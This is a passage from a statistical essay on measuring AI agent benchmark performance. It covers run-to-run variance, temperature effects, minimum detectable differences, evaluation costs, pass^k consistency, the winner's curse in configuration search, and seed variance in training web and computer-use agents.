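Going from 10 seeds to 30 would triple the number of runs and barely change the last column. The extra runs would still help detect a change in the agent on the same 33 templates.

### Repeated runs on WebArena and WorkArena

Little repeated-run data exists for these benchmarks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, note that earlier papers on web agents report a single run "with very few exceptions". They ran an agent based on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, three times on all 812 WebArena tasks. Its average success rate was 54.8%. It solved 43.3% of the tasks in all three runs and 65.4% in at least one, so it solved 22.1% in some runs but not others.

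Those three percentages are enough to split the variance. A task with one or two successes in three runs has an estimated $\sigma_i^2$ of $\frac13 \times \frac23 \times \frac32 = \frac13$, where the factor of 3/2 corrects for estimating the task's success rate from only three runs. For every other task, the estimate is zero. The average, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, is therefore about $0.221/3 = 0.074$, out of a total variance of $0.548 \times 0.452 = 0.248$. Random variation between runs of the same task accounts for about 30% of the variance, and differences between tasks account for the other 70%.

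| What the score should describe | One run | Three runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 812 tasks | 0.95 points | 0.55 | 0 |
| Other tasks of the same kind | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.46 |

These standard errors don't account for the similarity between tasks from the same template. Treating the three runs as 2,436 independent episodes would also be a mistake, as Miller warns. The binomial formula would then give a standard error of 1.0 points, which is too large for the first row and too small for the second.

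If random variation between runs of the same task also made up 30% of GPT-4o's variance in 2024, the run-to-run standard error of its 23.5% score was about 0.8 points. This is close to the 0.7 that Drouin and colleagues reported without explanation.

In the same data, two runs of this agent, with nothing changed between them, disagree on about 15% of tasks, which would be 24 of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. In the earlier comparison of an agent with and without guide text, 34 results changed. That comparison used a different agent, so the 15% figure is only a rough guide, but run-to-run variation could easily account for most of the 34 changes.

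On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of the three runs were 4.4 points apart, or eight tasks. Ye and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.0 points for that site, which is slightly too low because they divided by the number of runs instead of one less. Three runs also give an imprecise standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from about half to six times the estimate. Counting the tasks with mixed results is more precise because it uses all 812 tasks, although it misses disturbances that affect a whole run, such as a slow server. The two methods roughly agree on WebArena, where the corrected standard deviations for the six groups of tasks combine to a run-to-run error of 0.8 points for the full benchmark.

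Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, ran three models three times each on four WebArena sites. Their results for a plain agent on the 187 shopping tasks imply that chance within tasks accounts for 16% to 26% of the variance, depending on the model. They also tested agents with memory modules, which save notes or procedures from earlier tasks for use in later ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, a plain agent limited to ten steps averaged 45.8% on the shopping tasks, and an agent with the ReasoningBank memory module averaged 45.5%. Both varied by about 1.5 points from run to run, so a single run of each could have put either agent ahead.

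Memory also breaks the assumption that tasks are independent, because an unlucky failure early in a run changes the agent's notes, which affect later tasks. Ye and colleagues found a higher run-to-run standard deviation in 17 of 24 comparisons between an agent with memory and the same agent without it. This is only suggestive, since each standard deviation comes from three runs. Task order mattered too. ReasoningBank raised the score by 1.5 points in WebArena's default order, which starts with easier tasks, but lowered it by 4.5 points in shuffled orders. For agents with memory, a whole pass through the benchmark is one observation, so evaluating them requires several passes, preferably in different orders.

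On WorkArena level 1, Hajimiri and colleagues used three seeds per template and reported a success rate of 55.6 ± 2.9% for the plain agent with Qwen 3.6-27B. The 2.9 is the standard deviation of three scores, each from 33 episodes, and the figures are consistent with 17, 19 and 19 successes. The spread between seeds for the four agents in that table implies a variance within templates of about 0.06, roughly a quarter of the total. The standard error of the 55.6 would be about 8 points for a claim about new templates, so the 2.9 is a poor guide to how well the score generalises.

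### Evidence from coding and desktop agents

The largest study of repeated runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), tested programming agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported software problems to fix. It combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. This produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an attempt.

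The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. This range is larger than the usual difference between two runs, because the gap between the best and worst grows with the number of runs. The gap averages about three standard deviations for ten runs, but only 1.1 standard deviations for two. The standard deviations were mostly between 1.0 and 1.8 points. If each agent is run only once, an improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore easily be luck, as Bjarnason and colleagues argue.

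Scores seem to vary more between runs when interactions are longer. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested five models with ten random seeds on a benchmark in which models call software functions. Scores were fairly stable on single-turn tasks but deviated by up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks, because early differences changed what happened later. Bjarnason and colleagues observed the same mechanism when they found that two attempts at one task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Early differences can't build up this way on WebLINX, so its scores probably vary less between runs than WebArena's.

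Scores on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in web applications, describes one task on which the same model scored from 0 to 0.679 after identical resets. That task was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such swings are. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single machine-learning task systematically, with 52 runs for each of six pairs of agent and model. The standard deviation between runs of a typical pair was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairs' averages. Comparisons based on three runs per pair put the weaker pair ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Averaging across several tasks would reduce this noise.

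Very capable agents can be much steadier. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 desktop tasks from OSWorld. It scored 91.62 in four runs and 87.62 in the other, which gives 90.8 ± 1.8. Scores on 48 tasks were identical in all five runs, and the agent failed the other two tasks in the same run but solved them in the other four.

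The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the variation between runs. Counting only full successes, the agent solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. The success rates on the 50 tasks have a standard deviation of 33 points, so the standard error for a random sample of such tasks is $33/\sqrt{50} = 4.6$ points. The run-to-run error is 1.8 points for a single run and 0.8 for the average of five. More runs on the same 50 tasks would not remove the uncertainty about how the agent does on other tasks.

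### Why temperature 0 is not a substitute

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues were right that independent noise averages out. On WebArena, it shrinks to about one point. They considered model randomness a lesser concern partly because they believed that setting the temperature to 0 removes most of it, but the measurements do not support that belief.

In the coding study, temperature 0 didn't produce the expected drop in the standard deviation between runs. The standard deviation was higher than at the model's usual setting in four of six cases and never lower, but each estimate has an error of about a quarter of its size, so the increases may be chance. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests agents that build websites, also measured variation at temperature 0. Two of its experimental conditions were identical until the first attempt had finished, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one and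 failed in the other. With a second model, the results differed on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%). Those rates are not far below the 15% for GPT-5-mini on WebArena.

An agent can act differently on repeated runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the word it rates most likely. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding varies with the order of the calculations, which depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. These tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied words ranks higher. The agent may then click on something else and see a different page.

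Miller objects to lowering the temperature even where it works. Suppose, in his example of evenly spread probabilities, that each question has a one-word answer, true or false. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its probability of answering correctly was above one half, and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one run is still 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

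Lowering the temperature to 0 can also shift the average score. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score would rise from 67% to 75%. A web agent writes long sequences of words rather than a single answer, so the size and direction of the shift are hard to predict. In the coding study, DeepSWE-preview's score with one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature went from 1.0 to 0, while another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both. Researchers should therefore test an agent at the temperature people will use.

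### The smallest gap an evaluation can find

Before running a comparison, researchers can calculate its minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that it would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. This probability is the study's power. The threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors. When the true gap is $\delta$, the measured one scatters around $\delta$. It exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if $\delta$ lies another 0.84 standard errors above it, so

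$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\text{SE}_{A-B} \approx 2.8\,\text{SE}_{A-B}$$

If two agents with success rates near 45% are each tested on a separate sample of $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference between their rates is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.45 \times 0.55/n}$. If both agents attempt the same tasks, a correlation $r$ between their results multiplies this standard error by $\sqrt{1-r}$. The last column of the table below uses the correlation from the guide-text comparison, in which both agents used the same underlying model. All the figures assume that tasks are independent.

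| Episodes per agent | Unpaired | Paired, $r = 0.3$ | Paired, $r = 0.56$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 (WebArena-Lite) | 15.3 points | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| 330 (WorkArena level 1, ten seeds) | 10.9 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| 812 (WebArena) | 6.9 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Correlations within templates would increase these figures for claims about new templates. On WorkArena, they would probably more than double the unpaired one.

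A study with too few tasks usually misses a real gap between agents, and overstates the gap when it does find one. With 165 tasks and no pairing, only a measured gap above 10.7 points is significant. If one agent is truly 5 points better, every significant result in its favour overstates its lead at least twofold. Borderline results are also hard to replicate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o on WebArena in 2024 by 4.8 points, or 2.1 standard errors. Even if that was the true gap, a repeat of the study would find a significant difference little more than half the time.

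Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than they do for a single score. Pairing removes the difficulty that both agents share, so chance within tasks makes up more of what is left. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable difference includes both parts:

$$\delta = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the agents' true success probabilities. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their average variances within tasks, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of runs. In his example with 198 questions, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. His value of $\omega^2$ should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which changes these figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points. In another example, with no variance within questions, the same correction lowers the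 number of questions needed to detect a 3-point gap from 969 to 727.

Ye and colleagues' results give realistic values for WebArena. Suppose two agents have the same variances as the GPT-5-mini agent in that study, and the two agents' single-run results have a correlation of 0.5. Then $\omega^2$ is about 0.10 and the two variances within tasks sum to 0.147, so chance within tasks causes 60% of the variance of the gap.

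| Runs per agent on all 812 tasks | Detectable gap, tasks of this kind in general | Detectable gap, these 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Three runs are a reasonable default here. They give most of the improvement that repeated runs can bring to a general claim, and they make a gap of 2 to 3 points detectable on the fixed list of tasks. Further runs mainly help people who care about those particular tasks, such as developers checking whether a change broke something. The power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues also applies to a fixed list. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's summary, detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 coding tasks takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

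### What a full pass costs

Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues published what they paid to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024:

| Benchmark | Episodes | Cost of one pass | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena level 1 | 330 | $100 | $0.30 |
| WorkArena level 2 | 235 | $299 | $1.27 |
| WebArena | 812 | $139 | $0.17 |
| WebLINX | 2,650 turns | $105 | $0.04 |

Current prices vary widely between models. On the OSWorld tasks that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra at low effort cost $0.71 per task, Gemini 3.8 Flash $0.11 and GPT-5.6 Luna about $0.01. If WebArena tasks cost the same, one pass would cost about $580 with GPT-6 Astra, $90 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and $9 with GPT-5.6 Luna. Comparing two agents with three runs each would cost about $3,500 with GPT-6 Astra. The real costs could be quite different, because the tasks and page formats differ. Hajimiri and colleagues measured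 about 74,000 tokens (word fragments) per WebArena task for a plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash, so each dollar per million tokens adds about $60 to the cost of a pass.

Time can be the tighter limit on WebArena. Its tasks change shared websites, and some have to run in a fixed order so that one task's changes don't interfere with another. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues could run only two to four tasks at once, compared with up to 20 on a laptop for benchmarks without this problem. At 90 seconds per task, roughly GPT-6 Astra's time on OSWorld, one pass through the benchmark takes 20 hours running one task at a time and about 5 hours running four in parallel.

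A smaller set of tasks saves time and money on each run, but using those savings to repeat the runs can give a less precise estimate than running more tasks once. Five runs of WebArena-Lite take 825 episodes, about as many as one run of the full benchmark. With the GPT-5-mini variances, the standard error of the success rate for tasks in general would be 3.4 points for the five small runs and 1.75 for the single large one.

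Aggarwal and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by selecting 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks whose results best matched the full set, which reduced running time by 85%. They tested this method by leaving out one agent at a time and estimating its full score from tasks selected without using its results. The average error was 2.2 points with 50 tasks, but 4.4 with 49 and 4.2 with 51, so the low error at 50 is probably luck and about 4 points is more realistic. That is similar to the 4.0 points they got by sampling 50 tasks at random across levels of difficulty.

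Repeating only part of an experiment is a safer way to save money. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents on live websites, has up to 2,524 queries for each of 24 combinations of model and method. It called a full repetition prohibitive and instead repeated the evaluation three times for two of the six models. The standard deviations were at most 1.4 points, while the smallest gap it checked in the main results was 4.9 points, so run-to-run chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. The repeated runs don't show whether the gaps would hold with other queries.

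### Success on every attempt

Repeated runs also measure consistency: whether an agent keeps solving the same tasks or succeeds on different ones each time.

Two common measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. Both are averaged over all tasks. A task that the agent solved in $c$ of $m$ runs contributes $\binom{c}{k}\big/\binom{m}{k}$ to pass^k, which is the share of all selections of $k$ runs that contain only successes. It contributes $1-\binom{m-c}{k}\big/\binom{m}{k}$ to pass@k, which is the share that contain at least one success. For example, if the agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain only successes, so the task contributes 0.22 to pass^5. Raising the measured 80% to the fifth power would give 0.33, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average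 because it does not account for the uncertainty in the 80%.

| Agent and tasks | Attempts ($k$) | Average success | At least one success | All successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, WebArena | 3 | 54.8% | 65.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WebArena shopping | 3 | 47.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B, WebArena shopping | 3 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, WebArena shopping | 3 | 38.5% | 46.5% | 27.8% |
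| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 OSWorld tasks | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |

If GPT-5-mini had the same 54.8% chance of solving every WebArena task, it would solve only 16% of them in all three runs and 91% at least once. It actually solved 43% in all three runs and 65% at least once, which is much closer to the results of an agent that always solves the same tasks. Agents should be compared using the same number of attempts per task, $k$, because the share of tasks solved on every attempt can only fall or stay the same as $k$ grows.

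Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen each solved 101 of the 187 shopping tasks at least once, but Gemini solved 79 in every run and Qwen solved 72. Their average scores differ by less than two points, which barely reflects this difference in consistency. The seven-task gap could still be due to chance, so it needs an error bar as much as the averages do.

The higher figure, success on at least one attempt, is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and discard the others. That was possible in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's machine-learning task, where choosing the best of three attempts on a labelled test file reliably produced a better result. On a live shopping site, a failed attempt can't always be discarded, because the agent may already have ordered the wrong laptop.

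Ambiguous instructions can make an agent's results inconsistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated OSWorld tasks under different conditions and found that reliability depends partly on how clearly the task is specified. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the evaluator accepts only one, an agent that sometimes picks the other will look unreliable. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest letting agents ask about ambiguous instructions, which the standard versions of WebArena and WorkArena don't allow.

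## Choosing configurations and training agents without mistaking luck for improvement

Researchers usually try many versions of an agent before they publish a score, and keep the one that did best. Its score is too high on average, because luck helped it win. Training adds more luck, since two models trained the same way can perform quite differently.

### The best of ten equally good agents

Suppose a team tries ten configurations of a WorkArena agent, with 330 episodes each, and all ten have a true success rate of 42%. Each measured score has a standard error of 2.7 points. The scores scatter around 42%, and the highest of the ten is almost certain to be above it. On average, the excess is

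$$m_K \times \text{SE}$$

where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Configurations tried | $m_K$ | Expected excess of the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.2 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.8 |

With ten configurations, the team should expect a top score of about 46%, although none of them is better than 42%.

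Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the same formula for bidders and adds that, among ten bidders, one who knows the exact value wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Similarly, a thoroughly tested configuration will tend to lose to one of several barely tested ones.

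Real configurations differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of $s$ and each score has an independent standard error of $e$, the winner's expected lead over the average configuration splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,m_K}_{\text{real advantage}} \quad + \quad \underbrace{\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,m_K}_{\text{luck}}$$

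With ten configurations and $s = e = 2.7$ points, the winner scores 5.9 points above the average. Half of that lead is real, so the search was worth doing, but the winning score is 2.9 points too high.

The excess also shrinks when all the configurations attempt the same instances, because a hard set of instances lowers every score and doesn't favor any one configuration. If the scores of the ten equally good agents had a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess would fall from 4.2 to 2.9 points.

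### Fresh seeds and held-out tasks

The simplest remedy is to rerun the winner on instances that weren't used to choose it, which on WorkArena means new task seeds, and publish the second score. In the example, the expected score returns to 42%. This only works if the team accepts the result. If it tries the runner-up instead because the second score is disappointing, the new seeds have become part of the selection.

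In the WorkArena paper, Drouin and colleagues searched at random over agent settings on MiniWoB and WorkArena, fixed one configuration per language model, and ran the full evaluation with a different seed. They left WebArena out of the tuning because it has no fresh instances to draw. Developers who want to tune on WebArena can reserve some templates for tuning and others for the final test. Splitting by instance would be a weaker safeguard, because a setting that suits one instance of a template probably suits the others.

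In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. The final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 unused items when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

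They found the same problem in GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. With 16 validation items, the gain on the bank queries appeared to be 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. In the self-rewriting experiments, scoring on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a small final test is not enough to measure a small gain. None of these tasks involved a browser. Hu and Tang expect the curse to be worse where agents' random behaviour adds noise that differs between candidates.

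But better reporting did not lead to better choices. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a rewrite on half the items and accepting it only if it won on the other half. Over whole runs, this method ended 1.6 points below simply keeping the rewrite with the best score, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

Fresh seeds test the same kinds of work that the team tuned on, so a claim about browser work in general needs new templates as well. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) tested both in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 24 WorkArena templates, first to imitate a 70-billion-parameter teacher and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and its successful attempts guide its updates. On new seeds of the same 24 templates, the student scored 35.4% and the teacher 36.0%. On seven other templates, the student scored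 28.8% and the teacher 44.0%. The first comparison alone would suggest that the student had caught up. The second is rough evidence, though, because each of the seven templates accounts for about 14 points of the score.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A team that tests many changes will find some that seem to matter. If 13 changes have no effect and the tests are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 ($1 - 0.95^{13}$).

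The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The Holm correction is a little less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests $m$, the next smallest by $m-1$, and so on, and stops at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. Both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests share data. The number of tests has to include those the team ran but didn't publish. Neither correction lowers the winner's inflated score, so the winner still needs a fresh evaluation.

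### Memory and reasoning in the WorkArena ablations

An ablation switches one feature of an agent on or off and leaves the rest alone. Drouin and colleagues published 25 such changes: 5 for GPT-4o, 13 for GPT-3.5 and 7 for Llama 3. These are some of the WorkArena results, with the gap divided by its standard error for separate samples:

| Model and change | Before | After | Gap in standard errors |
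|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, memory added | 45.5 ± 2.2 | 42.4 ± 2.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5, memory added | 8.5 ± 1.3 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3, memory removed | 20.0 ± 2.3 | 18.8 ± 2.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning removed | 8.5 ± 1.3 | 6.1 ± 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3, step-by-step reasoning removed | 20.0 ± 2.3 | 8.5 ± 1.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, coordinates of elements added | 8.5 ± 1.3 | 4.5 ± 1.1 | 2.3 |

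"Memory" here means that the agent's prompt includes its reasoning from earlier steps. Drouin and colleagues write that "memory can hurt", because agents with memory tend to stick to early decisions, even wrong ones. They report seeing this mostly with the GPT agents.

For GPT-3.5, there is good evidence that memory hurts performance. Its successes fell from 28 to 10 out of 330 (p = 0.0008, or 0.01 after correcting for the 13 changes in its table). The printed standard errors may be unreliable, but the gap is still 3.0 standard errors with the larger binomial ones. On MiniWoB, memory also lowered GPT-3.5's score by 3.1 standard errors.

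With memory, GPT-4o succeeded on five fewer of the 165 WorkArena episodes. Its MiniWoB score also fell by 1.1 standard errors. The combined drop is about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. Removing memory from Llama 3, however, lowered its MiniWoB score by 7.6 points, or 5.1 standard errors. "Memory can hurt" is therefore a fair description of GPT-3.5 but not of these agents in general.

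The coordinates result is significant on its own, with a gap of 2.3 standard errors (p = 0.02), but not after correction. Its p-value is the second smallest of 13, so Holm's method multiplies it by 12, to 0.23.

Drouin and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning is crucial "for all three LLMs very clearly". Their results clearly support this for Llama 3. For GPT-3.5, the WorkArena evidence is weak, but removing step-by-step reasoning lowers the MiniWoB score by 11.1 points, which is more than seven standard errors. The GPT-4o table has no result without step-by-step reasoning, so no published number supports the claim for that model.

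On WorkArena, 23 of the 25 changes lowered the score. The random search may have found settings so good that almost any change made them worse. But a lucky starting score would also produce this pattern, because every change is compared with it.

The final evaluation provides a partial check on the starting scores. GPT-4o's starting configuration scored 45.5% in the ablations but 42.7% in the final results. If 42.7% were the right baseline, the agent with memory would trail it by only 0.3 points, although that comparison mixes two sets of instances. The other two models' scores also dropped, by just over 2 points each. One would expect such drops if the starting scores came from the search that chose the configurations.

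The different seed that Drouin and colleagues cite could also explain the drops on its own. The three drops combine to 1.8 standard errors, and an easier set of instances would have raised all three models' scores at once. On MiniWoB, Llama 3 did better in the final evaluation than in the ablations. Drouin and colleagues don't report how many configurations the search covered or whether any of its scores went into the ablation tables, so we can't tell whether selection contributed. The 42.7% is the safer estimate either way, because it was measured after the configuration was chosen.

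### Training the same agent again

Rerunning a prompted agent takes little compute, but measuring how much luck affected a trained agent's results requires training it again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes such a test on a language model, in which only the training seed changed. The spread in results was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report.

Few papers on trained web agents include this variation. *WEBSERV* (2025) reports single-run results on 110 tasks from WebArena-Lite without error bars, citing the cost of repeated evaluations and the practice of earlier papers as reasons. At a success rate of 50%, the binomial standard error for 110 tasks is 4.8 percentage points, not counting any variation from training.

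Agents with memory also learn, but from the test tasks themselves. When Ye and colleagues ran WebArena repeatedly, adding the ReasoningBank memory module widened the gap between the best and worst GitLab scores from 4.4 to 7.8 points. The module's average gain over the whole benchmark was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

### Where the variation comes from

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried to separate the sources of luck in training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter computer-use agent to correct particular mistakes on copies of well-known websites. On the copy of Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, the agent placed the right order and then kept clicking, so it had to learn to stop. On the copy of Indeed, a job site, it wrongly treated the remote-jobs filter as already on, so it had to learn to click the filter. They tested the trained agent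 on screenshots from such moments and scored it by the share on which it took the corrective action.

For each of three mistakes, they collected three separate batches of training data and trained with eight seeds on each batch. The standard deviations they report imply these shares of the variance:

| Source of variation | Stopping (Fiverr) | Choosing the right field (Shopify) | Clicking the filter (Indeed) |
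|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Training seed | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| Unexplained change from run to run | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Screenshots in the test | 23% | 35% | 7% |
| Repeating the evaluation | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Sahu and Pandey conclude that reseeding is never the main source of variation and that researchers should control the training data first. The seed's small share is not very surprising, because in this calculation a seed matters only if it helps or hurts with every batch of data, and there is little reason to expect that. They trained each combination of seed and batch only once, so any effect specific to one combination is counted as unexplained variance. A team that retrains on the same data with a new seed would see both the seed's share and the unexplained part, which together make up 44% to 60% of the variance. The data's share is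 very uncertain, since it comes from three batches.

Some of the unexplained part must be true randomness. In a related experiment on the Indeed task, the same configuration scored 0.05 the first time and 0.86 after retraining.

The Indeed results seem to have two peaks. In ten runs, about 40% of the scores clustered near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80, so hardly any run scored near the average of roughly one half. Sahu and Pandey put the chance of a failed run at about 30%, but three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07. They describe this as rejecting a single peak, but it misses the usual 5% threshold, though a second method did favour two peaks. With five runs, the test gave p = 0.38, so a smaller study would probably have missed the pattern.

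Replication led them to withdraw two of their own claims. The first was a learning curve from one seed, on which the score rose from 0.47 to 0.82 as the number of training examples grew from 4 to 16. Averaged over three sets of data, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.25 and then rose to 0.40. The second claim, made after an earlier draft had reported 0 out of 14, was that training could not teach the Indeed click at all. Five seeds of the same method then scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76 on new screenshots, so the original zero was one of the bad runs.

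They also estimated how often luck would reverse a published improvement. They used a 7.7-point gain that another paper had reported on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, and the standard deviation of about 30 points they had measured on their harder cases. With these figures, a comparison of two single runs would have the wrong sign 33% to 44% of the time. As a check, the gap between two such runs has a standard deviation of $30\sqrt{2} \approx 42$ points, and a normal distribution with that spread, centred on 7.7, falls below zero 43% of the time. By their estimate, distinguishing two such cases that differ by 18 points would take about 46 seeds for each.

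The 30-point figure is the weakest part of the wrong-sign estimate. It describes how reliably an agent learned one action on one website, whereas a benchmark score averages over many tasks and should vary far less. The estimate therefore applies to very unstable training and doesn't imply that a third of published gains are false.

The study has other limits. The variance shares come from three mistakes by one agent, and the two peaks from only one of those mistakes. A different model learned the same Indeed click without any failed runs. The websites and the training system are private, so nobody else can repeat the experiments.

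The score also measures task success only indirectly. The agent took the right action on 71% of the Shopify screenshots but completed none of five full Shopify tasks. On the LinkedIn task, the trained agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the original in 0 of 15 (p = 0.006). Sahu and Pandey added attempts on this task after seeing an early effect, partly "to tighten the interval and reach significance". This makes false positives more likely, so the p-value is too low, although a gap this large is probably real.

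### Choosing among 1,370 training runs

Vattikonda and colleagues tested 1,370 configurations on MiniWoB++ (an extended MiniWoB) and WorkArena, varying ten settings at random, but did not have the resources to repeat each configuration. Their conference abstract gives the number of configurations as 240.

To judge one setting, such as the learning rate, they bootstrapped the whole process of choosing a winner:

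1. Redraw runs at random from the collection, with weights that give each value of the setting an equal chance.
2. Find the best run in the redraw and note its value for the setting.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each value wins.

This method has an advantage over changing one setting at a time because it compares each value alongside other settings that suit it. A larger batch of examples, for instance, may need a different learning rate. The method also shows when the choice is unclear, because the wins are then split among several values.

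The bootstrap can't distinguish a good configuration from a lucky run. In an unweighted resample, the highest score appears about 63% of the time, and it is selected whenever it appears. The bootstrap is well known to fail for the maximum, although Vattikonda and colleagues describe their estimate of the best achievable score as unbiased. Trying more configurations doesn't solve this, because it also creates more chances for a lucky score. The paper acknowledges that a more exhaustive search could change its conclusions.

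Selection also affects their main results. For reinforcement learning, they averaged the top two of ten training seeds, which should score about 1.3 standard deviations above a typical run. They did this to make selection similar for both training methods, because the imitation run they built on was also in the top 10%. That is reasonable for comparing the methods, but someone who trains the agent once should expect a lower score. The printed errors average the standard errors within each of the top two runs, so they exclude differences between seeds.

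They also used new seeds of the training templates to choose which saved version of each model to keep. They first smoothed those scores over three evaluations, which reduces the winner's curse but doesn't remove it. On these seeds, adding reinforcement learning to imitation learning raised the Llama agent's WorkArena score from 28.4% to 35.4%, or 2.4 standard errors. On the seven templates not used for this choice, the score rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, less than one standard error.

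### Replicating the winner

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring example from OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that trains agents for programming and other computer tasks. They compared eight sources of data for reinforcement learning, with one training run each. The best source averaged 21.7% on three benchmarks and the next best 17.4%. Two more runs with the best source, which saved the model at a different step or used another learning rate, scored 21.2% and 19.7%. Both scores were lower than the first but still above the next best source. The other seven sources scored between 14.1% and 17.4%, and their order means little without repeat runs.

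An earlier stage of the project appears to show the winner's curse. Raoof and colleagues tested 95 ways of generating training tasks, and the best averaged 18.8%. In the next experiment, what seems to be the same recipe averaged 16.7% and scored lower on all three benchmarks.

The three replicates also varied more on small benchmarks than on large ones. They differed by 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but by 4.3 points on a 100-task subset. The replicates differed by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks that the team had kept out of development. Much of this was evaluation noise. When the team tested one trained model twice, its scores differed by up to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on a set of 50 finance tasks. Sahu and Pandey found no such noise because they scored single actions on fixed screenshots, where small differences can't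 build up over an episode.

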